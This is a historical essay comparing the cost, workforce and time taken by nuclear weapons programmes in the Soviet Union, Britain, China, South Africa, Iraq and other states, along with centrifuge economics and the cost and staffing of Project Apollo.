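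Few people volunteered for this work, so the secret police took over the mines and sent prisoners and Crimean Tatar deportees to work in them. In 1947 the Central Asian plants processed 176,000 tonnes of ore, enough for almost 25 tonnes of metal. At that rate, filling the production reactor once would have taken six years. Wellerstein observes in *Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project* (2012) that forced labour allowed the Soviet Union to use ore that would have been uneconomic for the United States to mine.

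Central Europe supplied the uranium that the Soviet Union lacked. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the experimental reactor. The following year the Soviet authorities discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the southern edge of their occupation zone. Most of the uranium in the first production reactor came from captured German stocks and from German and Czechoslovak mines. Medvedev writes that nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war worked in these mines in 1948.

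Even with a diagram of the Nagasaki bomb, the Soviet Union had to create a uranium mining industry, whereas the Manhattan Project could start with rich ore already stored in New York.

### Soviet workers and plants

Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people in total made the Soviet bomb, a share of the population similar to his figure for the United States. The official figures that Holloway gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation suggest that this comparison is wrong. They too come to just over 600,000, but for 1951, two years after the test:

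| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | Over 100,000 |
| Construction | Over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment, plutonium production and similar work | About 100,000 |

If these people all worked at the same time, the closest American figure is the peak workforce of 125,000, not the 485,000 hired over the whole war. About half of the Soviet workers were miners and prospectors, whom the American count mostly leaves out. The remaining 300,000 were still 2.4 times the American peak, but by 1951 the Soviet programme had grown well beyond what the first bomb required.

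Comparing two building sites avoids some of these problems. Chelyabinsk-40, the Soviet plutonium centre in the Urals, had 45,000 builders in 1948, according to Medvedev, almost exactly as many as Hanford at its peak. The Soviet builders were prisoners and soldiers, and they were building one production reactor, while Hanford had three. They had less machinery, so the similar numbers do not prove that the two plants needed the same amount of work. But even with espionage, the Soviet Union clearly still needed a very large construction force.

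Many of these builders had useful skills. According to the Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the atomic towns relied on Soviet citizens who had gained industrial experience after Germany deported them to work in its arms industry. Many of them went into Soviet camps when they came home after the war.

The reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 reached a chain reaction in June 1948. At its design power of 100 megawatts, it would produce enough plutonium for one bomb in about 80 days, at the rate that Popp and colleagues use for Germany. But the aluminium tubes holding the uranium corroded, and the operators had to shut the reactor down in January 1949. The country had too little fresh uranium for a second load, so the managers decided to save the fuel by having workers, including thousands of prisoners, remove and sort 39,000 highly radioactive blocks by hand.

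This took 39 days, by Medvedev's account. Holloway recalls that the reactor closed for a year, but that would leave only about two months of operation before the test in August. Official data record 2,089 cases of radiation sickness among plant staff while plutonium production was starting up, but they omit prisoners and soldiers. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway 2004), a review of a Russian history of the industry, connects the neglect of workers' health with the determination to get quick results.

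Spies could tell Kurchatov that a graphite reactor would work, but his operators still had to learn how to run theirs. Enrichment caused even more trouble, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had expected a bomb in 1947, but the first test came in 1949, four years after Stalin's order.

### Britain

Britain had been ahead of the United States in 1941. After a 1943 agreement, its scientists joined the American project, most of them at Los Alamos. They learned a great deal about bomb design there, but the Americans kept them out of the factories that made plutonium. In 1946 the McMahon Act ended most sharing of atomic information, even with Britain.

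When a secret British cabinet committee discussed the bomb in October 1946, the ministers Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps opposed it as too expensive, according to History Today's *First British Atomic Bomb Test*. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, replied, "We have got to have this thing over here whatever it costs." *What's the context?* (2022) dates the formal decision to build the bomb to 8 January 1947, five years and nine months before Britain's first test.

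The British programme turned out to be fairly cheap. The UK Defence Journal puts it at about 11% of the Ministry of Supply's budget from 1946 to 1952, and its total cost at slightly more than a sixth of the defence budget for 1948 alone. A commonly quoted total is about £105 million, or roughly 0.1% of British output over those seven years, about half the American share. The £105 million is a weak measure of the bomb's cost because it covers all atomic energy work, including some civil research.

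Britain saved money by choosing plutonium for its first bomb. Its scientists knew that the plutonium bomb had used its material more efficiently, and that a natural-uranium reactor would cost less than an enrichment plant. At the exchange rates of the period, Britain's £105 million was worth between $290 million and $420 million, or 42% to 60% of the $701 million estimated earlier for a plutonium-only American project. Prices had risen since the war, so the real saving was larger, but British wages were lower. Britain also spread the work over nearly twice as many years, so it needed less plant.

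### China and Soviet aid

China's leaders approved a nuclear weapons programme on 15 January 1955, its official start date (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The Soviet Union at first helped only with peaceful research, although Mao Zedong intended from the beginning to use this help for a bomb. This help included joint uranium prospecting, a heavy-water research reactor, a cyclotron, and places for Chinese physicists at an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow (Shen and Xia, *Between Aid and Restriction*, 2012).

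In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to much more, including help with enrichment, plutonium separation and warhead design, and promised a sample atomic bomb. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Ambition Grows*, the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai regard this as the most extraordinary of the agreements between the two countries. Lewis and Xue, who wrote the standard account, *China Builds the Bomb*, argue that the Soviet Union had offered aid because it needed Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia, using Chinese archives opened later, reject this and argue that Nikita Khrushchev was repaying Mao for supporting him against rivals in Moscow.

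The aid depended on that friendship. After China shelled the island of Jinmen in 1958 without consulting Moscow, Khrushchev began to doubt that he could trust Mao with nuclear weapons. He withheld the sample bomb in 1959, and the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960.

Their departure left China with incomplete designs, missing equipment and too few people who knew how to finish the plants. Shen and Xia conclude that it may have slowed the programme considerably but came too late to stop it. In 1957 the responsible ministry planned to have a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962. Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou started in 1962, and the first test, of a uranium bomb, followed in October 1964. A delay of a year or two is plausible, though the economic collapse of the same period may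 have caused some of it.

Training was probably the longest-lasting part of the aid. One Chinese official told Shen that the Institute of Physics had about 60 nuclear physicists when a Soviet team arrived in 1957 and 6,000 when its leader left in 1959. The larger number must include students and technicians. The CIA's mid-1960s assessment, *Cost of the Program*, estimates that 300 to 1,000 scientists and engineers worked on China's nuclear programme.

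China protected the programme by depriving other projects of resources. Guidelines from July 1958, quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, state that any other reconstruction projects "will have to take second place". The CIA thought the loss of skilled people was more serious than the expense. Scientists who worked on weapons could not develop the chemical industry, which made fertiliser, or train the next generation. Two of China's largest steel mills were still crippled five years after the Soviet withdrawal, apparently because the country could not design and make precision rolling mills.

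### How much China spent

Barnett, an officer at the US Army War College, estimated that China spent $2.5 billion from 1957 to the first test, which is about 0.7% of Chinese output over the period, using the figures in his essay. He put current spending at $470 million a year, about 1.1% of output in 1964 and 2.6% of a rough figure for government spending. By these estimates, the burden on China was around three times that of the Manhattan Project on the United States.

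None of these figures is reliable. Barnett found published estimates ranging from about $250 million to more than $2.5 billion, and one estimate, 2% of output, could mean as much as $6.8 billion. Space Daily gives $4.1 billion, attributed only to "Western experts". Barnett's own estimate included electromagnetic separation equipment that nobody had reported seeing, because he doubted that Lanzhou could have produced enough uranium in time.

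A more basic weakness is that Barnett's method assumes American costs. He listed the plants that China must have had and priced them from similar American operations, so his figure cannot show whether China built them more cheaply than the United States did. The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* warns that such a figure may have little to do with the labour and materials a country actually uses. Barnett's comparison with fertiliser better shows what China gave up. India had bought a fertiliser plant for $65 million, so $2.5 billion would have paid for 38 of them, enough to meet the lowest estimate of China's total need.

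### The three programmes compared

An asterisk marks a weak estimate.

| | Soviet Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 170 million | 50 million | Over 700 million |
| Output compared with the US | About a third, 1950* | About a quarter, 1950* | About 6%, 1964* |
| Workforce | Over 600,000 in 1951, including miners | – | 300 to 1,000 scientists and engineers* |
| Cost to first test | – | £105 million* | $2.5 billion* |
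| Decision to first test | 4 years | 5¾ years | 9¾ years |
| Outside help | Spies, German uranium and specialists | Wartime work at Los Alamos | Soviet training, designs and equipment until 1960 |

The Chinese output figure uses an assumed exchange rate, which probably understates what the economy could produce. The Soviet and British figures allow for differences in prices. A cost estimate for the Soviet programme would mean little, because the state set prices and paid many of the workers little or nothing.

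### What a follower saved

Stealing the American design could save the Soviet Union only the expense of design work. Los Alamos and general research together accounted for less than 8% of American spending on the bomb by the end of 1945. The Soviet Union still bore some of that expense, because it built its own version of Los Alamos, the closed town of Arzamas-16. According to Medvedev, more than 10,000 prisoners were working there by the end of 1947.

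Knowing which routes worked was worth far more. By the earlier estimate, an American project that chose only plutonium would have cost 37% of the actual total. Britain took advantage of this saving, but the Soviet Union built reactors and enrichment plants at the same time. Its main enrichment site had contributed nothing to the plutonium bomb it tested, though the camp there held 10,000 prisoners at the time of the test. Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible and then an arsenal, so he paid for a second route as insurance, which a government seeking only one bomb could have skipped.

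Knowledge does not appear to have made the plants themselves much cheaper. The CIA reports that France's gaseous diffusion plant at Pierrelatte, built some twenty years after K-25, officially cost $1,028 million, about twice what the Americans had spent on K-25 by the end of 1945. Inflation accounts for most of the difference, and the plants differed in capacity, but France had clearly not found a cheap way to repeat the process. The agency's other assessment concluded that earlier Soviet research had probably reduced China's development costs. The agency expected production to cost more relative to research in China than in the United States or France, because China had to create supporting industries that those countries already had.

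## Nuclear weapons programmes in smaller states: the smallest scale that succeeded

By 1989 South Africa had built six atomic bombs with a weapons staff of about 300. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* put the programme's cost at $250 million, a little over 1% of the Manhattan Project's after a rough adjustment for inflation. Iraq spent about $1 billion in the 1980s without producing any of the highly enriched uranium it wanted for a bomb. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers with economies far smaller than America's.

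### South Africa

South Africa's bomb grew out of a civilian nuclear programme that had foreign help from the start. Its staff trained in Europe and the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, according to a history by the Institute for Science and International Security. The United States supplied a research reactor, which started up in 1965, and sent fuel for it until 1975.

A South African team began secret research on uranium enrichment in a small warehouse in central Pretoria. By the end of 1967 it could enrich uranium in the laboratory, and in early 1969 the government decided to build a pilot plant, the Y-Plant. The plant used an aerodynamic process, which its engineers got working after years of trial and error. They began starting up the plant in 1974. It produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for one bomb in the second half of 1979. At its best it could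 have made enough for roughly one more each year, but it also had to produce reactor fuel.

The programme took five years to produce the first bomb's worth of uranium if counted from 1974, when Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on a nuclear explosive, and ten years if counted from the decision to build the Y-Plant. Officials disagree about when the programme's purpose became military. President F.W. de Klerk, who disclosed the programme in 1993, said 1974, while Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said 1977.

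In the early 1980s South Africa's weapons programme, run by the state arms company Armscor, employed about 100 people. Of these, 40 worked directly on weapons, including 20 who built the bombs, and the rest were administrators and security staff. By 1989 the total had risen to 300, about half of them in weapons work. These figures leave out the people who ran the Y-Plant, so they should be compared with the 2,500 people at Los Alamos rather than the Manhattan Project's 125,000.

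The budgets were small too. Armscor's weapons programme cost about 10 million rand a year to run in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million by the end. A new complex and improvements to the old building cost another 36 million. The Institute for Science and International Security converts the running costs to $2.9 million and $5.9–7.4 million a year at the mid-1990s exchange rate. That rate understates the early budgets, since a rand was worth about a dollar in the early 1980s.

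Ten years of running costs at these rates, plus the buildings, would total 136–286 million rand, or about $40–84 million at the Institute's exchange rate. If the $250 million estimate used a similar exchange rate, no more than about a third of the money went to making the bombs. Most of the rest presumably paid for enriched uranium. The Manhattan Project spent an even larger share on fissile material.

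The Institute describes the total cost as a tiny fraction of South Africa's defence budget, but the government still worried about the expense. In 1985 it limited the programme to seven bombs, partly because President P.W. Botha saw that costs could escalate. An Armscor official later said that even 12 million rand for a single test facility might have been too much.

South Africa built its nuclear weapons only partly on its own, although Foreign Minister Pik Botha said in 1993, "What we did, we did on our own." The enrichment programme bought important instruments and valves abroad, as well as a little uranium gas from France, and the weapons programme imported machine tools and furnaces. Engineers had to develop the parts they could not buy, and they could do so because South Africa already had capable industries. The country also mined its own uranium as a by-product of gold. The Institute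 judges that it relied less on imports than Iraq or Pakistan did.

### Israel, Pakistan and North Korea

None of these three governments has published what its programme cost or how many people worked on it, and Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons. The evidence about how long the work took is better.

Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts seventeen projects in which a country's top leaders clearly committed themselves to building a bomb. He ends the count at the first test, or, for Israel and Pakistan, at the point when they allegedly had usable weapons without a test. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Hymans's book on the subject, give the results by period:

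| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Israel belongs to the earlier period, along with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. The three later successes were South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Michael Chase, one of the reviewers, notes that South Africa was relatively quick. If it took five to ten years, Pakistan and North Korea must have averaged between 20 and 23 years for the three to average 17.

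All three countries had outside help. France supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who became the best-known figure in Pakistan's programme, learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for URENCO, a European enrichment consortium, and took information home. The Soviet Union provided North Korea with a research reactor and training.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, did not give it a dependable weapon. In 2013 Gaurav Kampani, another of the reviewers, still called the country "hugely unsuccessful" at making warheads that exploded reliably. That judgement is now out of date, since North Korea's sixth test, in 2017, was far more powerful than any before it. A poor and isolated state can evidently build a nuclear arsenal if it is willing to work on it for decades, though taking that long gives rivals time to respond.

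### Iraq before 1991

In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons programme. Hymans argues that the reactor had not been a real threat and that the attack made Iraqi scientists enthusiastic about building a bomb.

Iraq revived electromagnetic separation, the calutron method that the United States had abandoned as uneconomic after the Second World War. Iraq had trouble copying the process. According to Kampani, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar insisted on his own variation instead of the proven American equipment.

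After nearly a decade and about $1 billion, Iraq's programme had produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Robert Kelley, a former inspector for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called the programme "a spectacular failure". He thought it was probably among the most expensive industrial undertakings in history for the amount of material it produced.

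Iraq also had a small stock of highly enriched uranium, supplied by France and Russia. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash programme to turn this stock into a single bomb within months. That programme also ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. Having the uranium would have spared Iraq the most expensive part of the work, but its engineers still had to build the weapon.

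The table brings together what is known about the five programmes. An asterisk marks an average over several countries.

| | Time taken | Cost | Staff | Main foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7 years* | – | – | French reactor |
| South Africa | 5 to 10 years | $250 million | 100 to 300, weapons work only | Training, a research reactor, equipment |
| Pakistan | 20 to 23 years* | – | – | European centrifuge technology |
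| North Korea | 20 to 23 years* | – | – | Soviet reactor and training |
| Iraq | Nearly 10 years, without success | $1 billion | – | Equipment and reactor fuel |

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design a bomb without using secret information. The laboratory wanted to know how hard this would be for the next country that tried, which analysts then called the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

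The physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but Dobson and Selden did not finish their final draft until December 1966. The work took three person-years in total. After a "hypothetical test" in April 1967 and a round of briefings, James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told them that their bomb would have worked. Its explosion would have been on the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

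Three person-years is a tiny fraction of what Los Alamos needed during the war. But the later designers knew that a bomb was possible, could read two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics, and had access to Livermore's computers. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

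The participants in the Nth Country Experiment didn't build anything. Wellerstein stresses in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that a paper design is a very small step compared with producing the fissile material and assembling a working device. Iraq's failed crash programme supports his point about assembly.

Livermore's report on the Nth Country Experiment identified plutonium production as the major expense of a new nuclear state's bomb. It gave $60 million as a typical estimate for the plant, which would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year to run. The plant would cost far less than the $390 million the Manhattan Project spent on Hanford, but it would still be a substantial industrial project, whereas the experiment's bomb design had needed three people and some computer time. The experiment suggests that by the 1960s a small group could do much of the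 theoretical work of Los Alamos, but a country still needed a smaller version of Hanford or Oak Ridge to produce plutonium or enriched uranium.

### How the centrifuge reduced the size of the plant

The gas centrifuge greatly reduced the size of an enrichment plant. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect nearer the wall. One centrifuge separates the isotopes much better than one barrier in a gaseous diffusion plant, so the uranium passes through far fewer steps. A centrifuge plant also needs far less pumping, which uses most of a diffusion plant's electricity.

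Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. He concluded that nearly every state could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces his comparison of a small centrifuge plant with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The table adds the cost of the wartime plant from Hewlett and Anderson's figures.

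| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12,000 at the peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | Nearly three times as much as Detroit | One diesel generator |
| Cost | $512 million | As little as $20 million in 2014 |

Kemp's figure for Oak Ridge's electricity use, three times that of Detroit, is probably much too high. Detroit had about 1.6 million people in 1940. If they used the national average of about 1,950 kilowatt-hours per person a year, the city's average load would have been some 360 megawatts. Three times that is nearly 1,100 megawatts, but by Reed's figures the whole Oak Ridge site averaged 269 megawatts in its busiest month. Kemp's figure could be right only if Detroit, a centre of the wartime arms industry, used far less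 electricity per person than the rest of the country.

The Army built its plant in a hurry to supply several bombs and then an arsenal, while Kemp describes one that would make enough uranium for a single bomb each year. The smaller output explains part of the difference in size, but the rest is still very large. The Oak Ridge plant cost more than $5 billion, adjusted for inflation in the same way as the Manhattan Project's total, so $20 million is less than 0.5% of its cost.

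Lower electricity use also gave governments more choice about where to build, since a plant that can run on a diesel generator does not need a regional power system like the TVA's.

But $20 million would pay only for the enrichment plant. A country must also mine and process uranium, learn to run the centrifuges and build the weapon. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, claimed that anyone with $100 million could become a nuclear power. Of the two small programmes with a published cost, South Africa's spent two and a half times Tenet's figure, and Iraq's spent ten times his figure and failed. Neither relied mainly on centrifuges, so their budgets do not disprove Kemp's estimate for a plant, but they show how much a programme can spend on everything else, including mistakes.

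### The industry behind a small workshop

Better general technology explains much of the change. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp says the engineering and manufacturing tools for making centrifuges were state of the art in the 1950s. Ordinary industrial tools later surpassed them, and he says the technical barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

A small team can do the work today because other industries have already developed what it needs. A workshop with a modern lathe relies on the factory that made the lathe, the steelworks that supplied that factory and the electronics firms that made the lathe's controls. The $20 million includes none of this. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which tied up whole factories, a small centrifuge programme needs so little from the world's manufacturers that it hardly competes with their other customers.

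The project has become much smaller and needs a much smaller share of existing industry, while the total industry it draws on has grown enormously since 1945. A country cut off from world trade would not get much of this reduction in scale unless it could make the tools itself. Even South Africa, which had strong reasons to be self-sufficient, imported many of its machines.

But buying equipment is not enough. Libya bought plans for a bomb and a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from Khan's network. Its programme made almost no progress, and after Libya gave it up in 2003, IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. An American commission on intelligence concluded that a state able to buy the parts may still be unable to "put them together and make them work".

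Foreign training may also harm a weapons programme. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists and engineers to Western laboratories from the early 1950s, and thousands of its technical professionals eventually emigrated. Hymans thinks this emigration hurt its bomb programme more than the training helped. Matthew Fuhrmann, a third contributor to the roundtable, doubts that this was common. He points out that India clearly benefited from foreign help with peaceful nuclear technology, and argues that Iraq, Libya and Syria would probably have done better with more trained people.

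### Why later programmes took longer

Hymans found that nuclear weapons programmes begun after 1970 were slower and less successful than earlier ones, the reverse of what would be expected if building a bomb had simply become easier. In the introduction to *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he criticises "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting the bomb is no longer very difficult and that its spread is therefore inevitable.

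He blames bad management. In his account, the early programmes worked well because scientists and engineers controlled their own work and felt committed to the goal. This is easier in states whose institutions stop politicians from interfering in technical decisions. A leader who dominates the state is more likely to impose unrealistic demands, promote loyal followers and set experts against one another. The more such a leader wants the bomb, the more he tends to interfere. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, a review of the book, agrees that how leaders organise a programme is likely to decide whether it succeeds.

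Hymans argues that lack of money does not explain the failures well, since the countries that failed had a higher average income per head when they started than those that succeeded. He also gives only limited credit for the slowdown to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and the slowdown had already begun by then.

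Iraq is his main example of failure. He says the leadership's distrust and bullying gradually wore down the scientists' morale, while the programme came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers. China is his main example of a programme that avoided the problem. Its manager, General Nie Rongzhen, told the scientists, "As a manager, I am a servant," and protected them from Mao's politics.

Kampani instead puts more of the blame on Jafar's authoritarian style, a shortage of technical staff and weak industry than on political interference. Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. His son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control only in 1987, when the programme was already in trouble. Kampani also asks why the same government succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons if political interference was the main obstacle.

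Fuhrmann finds exceptions elsewhere. The Soviet Union had a domineering leader and ran the second-fastest nuclear programme in history. The United States ran the fastest, but scores lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann thinks urgency also mattered and that Hymans dismisses it too quickly, since the Manhattan Project's speed is hard to explain without the war.

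These objections weaken the claim that the type of state determines the result, but not the narrower claim that a badly run programme can waste a great deal of money. South Africa succeeded after spending a quarter as much as Iraq, which supports Hymans's case. But South Africa had better industry and a longer-established nuclear programme as well as steadier management, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three.

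Kemp partly agrees with Hymans. He calls the ability to run a research and development programme the remaining hard part, but he finds only one or two cases in the history of the centrifuge, Libya and possibly Iraq, in which a country's institutions were the limiting factor. Hymans found that only three of the ten later programmes had succeeded. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Kemp measures success by whether a country developed a centrifuge, while Hymans measures it by whether the country built a bomb.

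Many capable countries never tried to build a bomb. Kemp lists more than a dozen countries that developed centrifuge technology independently, including Italy and Sweden, which stopped there. Hymans's record after 1970 therefore leaves out many of the states that could have worked fastest, so the average of 17 years is a better measure of the countries that tried than of what the technology requires. Chase names Japan and South Korea among the countries most likely to succeed, perhaps fairly quickly, if they decided to build a bomb.

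## Apollo: a Moon landing built on an existing aerospace industry

Project Apollo, the American programme to put people on the Moon, cost about $26 billion over 14 years and made six landings between July 1969 and December 1972. In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. American companies had already sold about $25 billion worth of missiles between 1950 and 1960, so Apollo could start with companies, engineers and managers whose experience the military had largely paid for.

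### What Apollo cost

The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's cost at $19.4 billion for fiscal years 1960 to 1973, or $97.9 billion in 2008 dollars. Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, reached a higher total of $25.8 billion in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019). He used every budget NASA sent to Congress for fiscal years 1961 to 1974, each of which lists what the agency had committed to contracts two years earlier. His total is within 1.6% of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973.

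The newer figures in the table come from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

| | Congressional Research Service | The Planetary Society |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V rocket | $6.4 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Command and service modules, which carried the crew to lunar orbit and back | $3.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Lunar module, which landed | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
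| Other direct costs | $7.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Facilities, salaries and overhead | – | $5.2 billion |
| Total | $19.4 billion | $25.8 billion |

Most of the difference is the $5.2 billion for space centres, launch sites, tracking stations and civil servants' salaries, without which Apollo could not have flown. Dreier also found errors in the NASA table behind the $19.4 billion, such as showing no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although it first flew in 1961. His total is more complete, but it still depends on what he chose to count. It would rise to $28 billion if it included the robotic lunar probes and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised meeting other spacecraft in orbit.

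The Planetary Society's total is $309 billion in 2025 dollars, more than three times the older estimate, which was in 2008 dollars. Including the indirect costs and correcting the errors multiplies the older estimate by only 1.3. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from using 2025 prices instead of 2008 prices, and from using a price index NASA designed for aerospace projects.

NASA first estimated that Apollo would cost about $20 billion, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, part of a NASA history copied online by American Spacecraft. The direct costs came to almost exactly that, and the full cost was 29% higher. Vannevar Bush's estimate for the Manhattan Project was a fifth of the final cost. NASA's estimate was closer partly because James Webb, who ran the agency for most of the 1960s, raised the early figures as far as he could to allow for later cuts. NASA was also buying from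 companies that had priced missiles for years, whereas nobody had built a plutonium plant in 1942.

### Why the peak share is 0.4% or 0.8% of GDP

Apollo's spending peaked in fiscal 1966, when it was 0.4% of GDP according to the Congressional Research Service. Epoch AI's figure of around 0.8% covers all of NASA, including its science satellites, planetary probes and aeronautics research.

Both shares can be checked against American gross national product, a measure close to GDP, which the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1967* (1967) gives as $739.6 billion in 1966.

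| What is counted | Fiscal 1966 | Share of 1966 output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, direct costs only | $3.0 billion | 0.41% |
| NASA's research and development account | $4.5 billion | 0.61% |
| All NASA spending | $5.9 billion | 0.80% |

The Congressional Research Service describes the $4.5 billion as NASA's total funding, but it probably covers only research and development. Dreier found that the yearly NASA totals in the published table leave out construction and administration.

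The 0.4% share for Apollo also leaves out its indirect costs. Scaling it up in proportion to Dreier's total gives 0.54%. Most of the construction money was spent before 1966, so Apollo's peak share was probably about 0.5%. Statisticians have since revised the output figure upwards, which makes all these shares slightly smaller.

The share of the federal budget also depends on whether the figure covers Apollo alone or all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service gives 2.2% for Apollo at its peak, while American Spacecraft gives 5.3% for NASA in 1965.

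Apollo's average annual cost, as a share of GDP, was about the same as the Manhattan Project's. Dreier calculates in his spreadsheet, *Project Apollo 1960*, that Apollo would have cost $655 billion if it had taken up the same share of the economy in 2020. That is about 3.1% of that year's American GDP of about $21 trillion. Spread over 14 years, it averages 0.22% a year, compared with 0.23% for the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1945. Apollo cost more in total because it lasted more than three times as long.

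### The 400,000 workers

The usual figure of 400,000 workers for Apollo is close to the peak for all of NASA. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) counts 411,000 people in 1965, of whom 34,300 (8.3%) were NASA employees and 376,700 worked for contractors. American Spacecraft gives the same 376,700 for contractor employees on Apollo alone, which must be too high because NASA's other programmes also had contractors.

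A reasonable estimate of Apollo's workforce in 1965 is 250,000 people, twice the Manhattan Project's peak of 125,000. According to Van Nimmen and colleagues, Apollo never made up more than 60% of NASA's overall effort. If its share of workers was similar, it had at most about 247,000. Apollo took two-thirds of NASA's research and development account in fiscal 1966, and applying that share instead gives about 274,000.

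Apollo needed most of these people years before the first landing. NASA's total workforce, including contractors, was 46,700 in 1960 and almost nine times that in 1965. By 1968 it had fallen 40%, to 246,200. In 1971, with landings still under way, it was about 150,000.

NASA relied on contractors much more than its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had done most of its research itself. By fiscal 1962 about 90% of NASA's spending went on outside goods and services. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* puts the number of Apollo contractors at more than 500. NASA's procurement actions, such as placing or changing a contract, rose from roughly 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 by 1965.

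### How the Saturn V drew on aircraft and missile work

The Saturn V, which launched all the Moon landings, had three stages, each built by a different aircraft manufacturer.

| Part of the Saturn V | Main contractor | Earlier products |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Boeing | B-29 and B-52 bombers, Minuteman missiles |
| Second stage | North American Aviation | P-51 and F-86 fighters |
| Third stage | Douglas Aircraft | DC-3 airliners, Thor missiles |
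| Engines | Rocketdyne, a division of North American | Engines for Atlas and Thor missiles |
| Instruments | IBM | Commercial and military computers |

These companies used more than 250 subcontractors. By March 1968, the contracts for the three stages were NASA's third, fourth and fifth largest. NASA's largest contract was with North American for the command and service modules, and its second largest was with Grumman, another aircraft maker, for the lunar module.

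Some of the engines and plants were older than Apollo. Rocketdyne had started work on the F-1, the first stage's engine, for the Air Force. Boeing built most of the first stages at Michoud, a government factory near New Orleans that dated from the Second World War.

NASA also inherited people and organisations from the armed forces. In 1960 it took over the Army's Saturn project and the team of Wernher von Braun, who had led development of Germany's V-2 rocket. That July about 4,300 Army employees transferred to NASA's new Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The launch centre in Florida began with about 200 people from the Army's missile agency and grew to 2,900 civil servants in seven years, according to *Apollo Program Management, Kennedy Space Center, Florida*. General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Air Force's Minuteman missile programme, took charge of Apollo's central office.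 His system for managing cost, schedule and reliability together also came from military projects.

Even experienced contractors needed close supervision. When the second stage had problems, von Braun's engineers took apart every one that North American delivered and inspected each part. This took so long that production almost halted. Webb told them to stop because NASA had to trust American industry. At a meeting about the dispute, one engineer held up a rag as an example of what they had found inside the stages. As a compromise, NASA agreed to spend 10% of its funding on keeping its own expertise, partly so that it could check contractors' work. A government without a team like von Braun's could have signed the same contracts, but it might have missed the contractors' mistakes.

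NASA did have to build the Manned Spacecraft Center near Houston to control the flights and a large rocket test site in Mississippi, and it greatly expanded the launch centre in Florida. According to American Spacecraft, this work cost more than $2.2 billion, 90% of it spent before 1966. That is about 9% of Apollo's total cost, whereas "plant" accounted for 73% of the Manhattan Project's.

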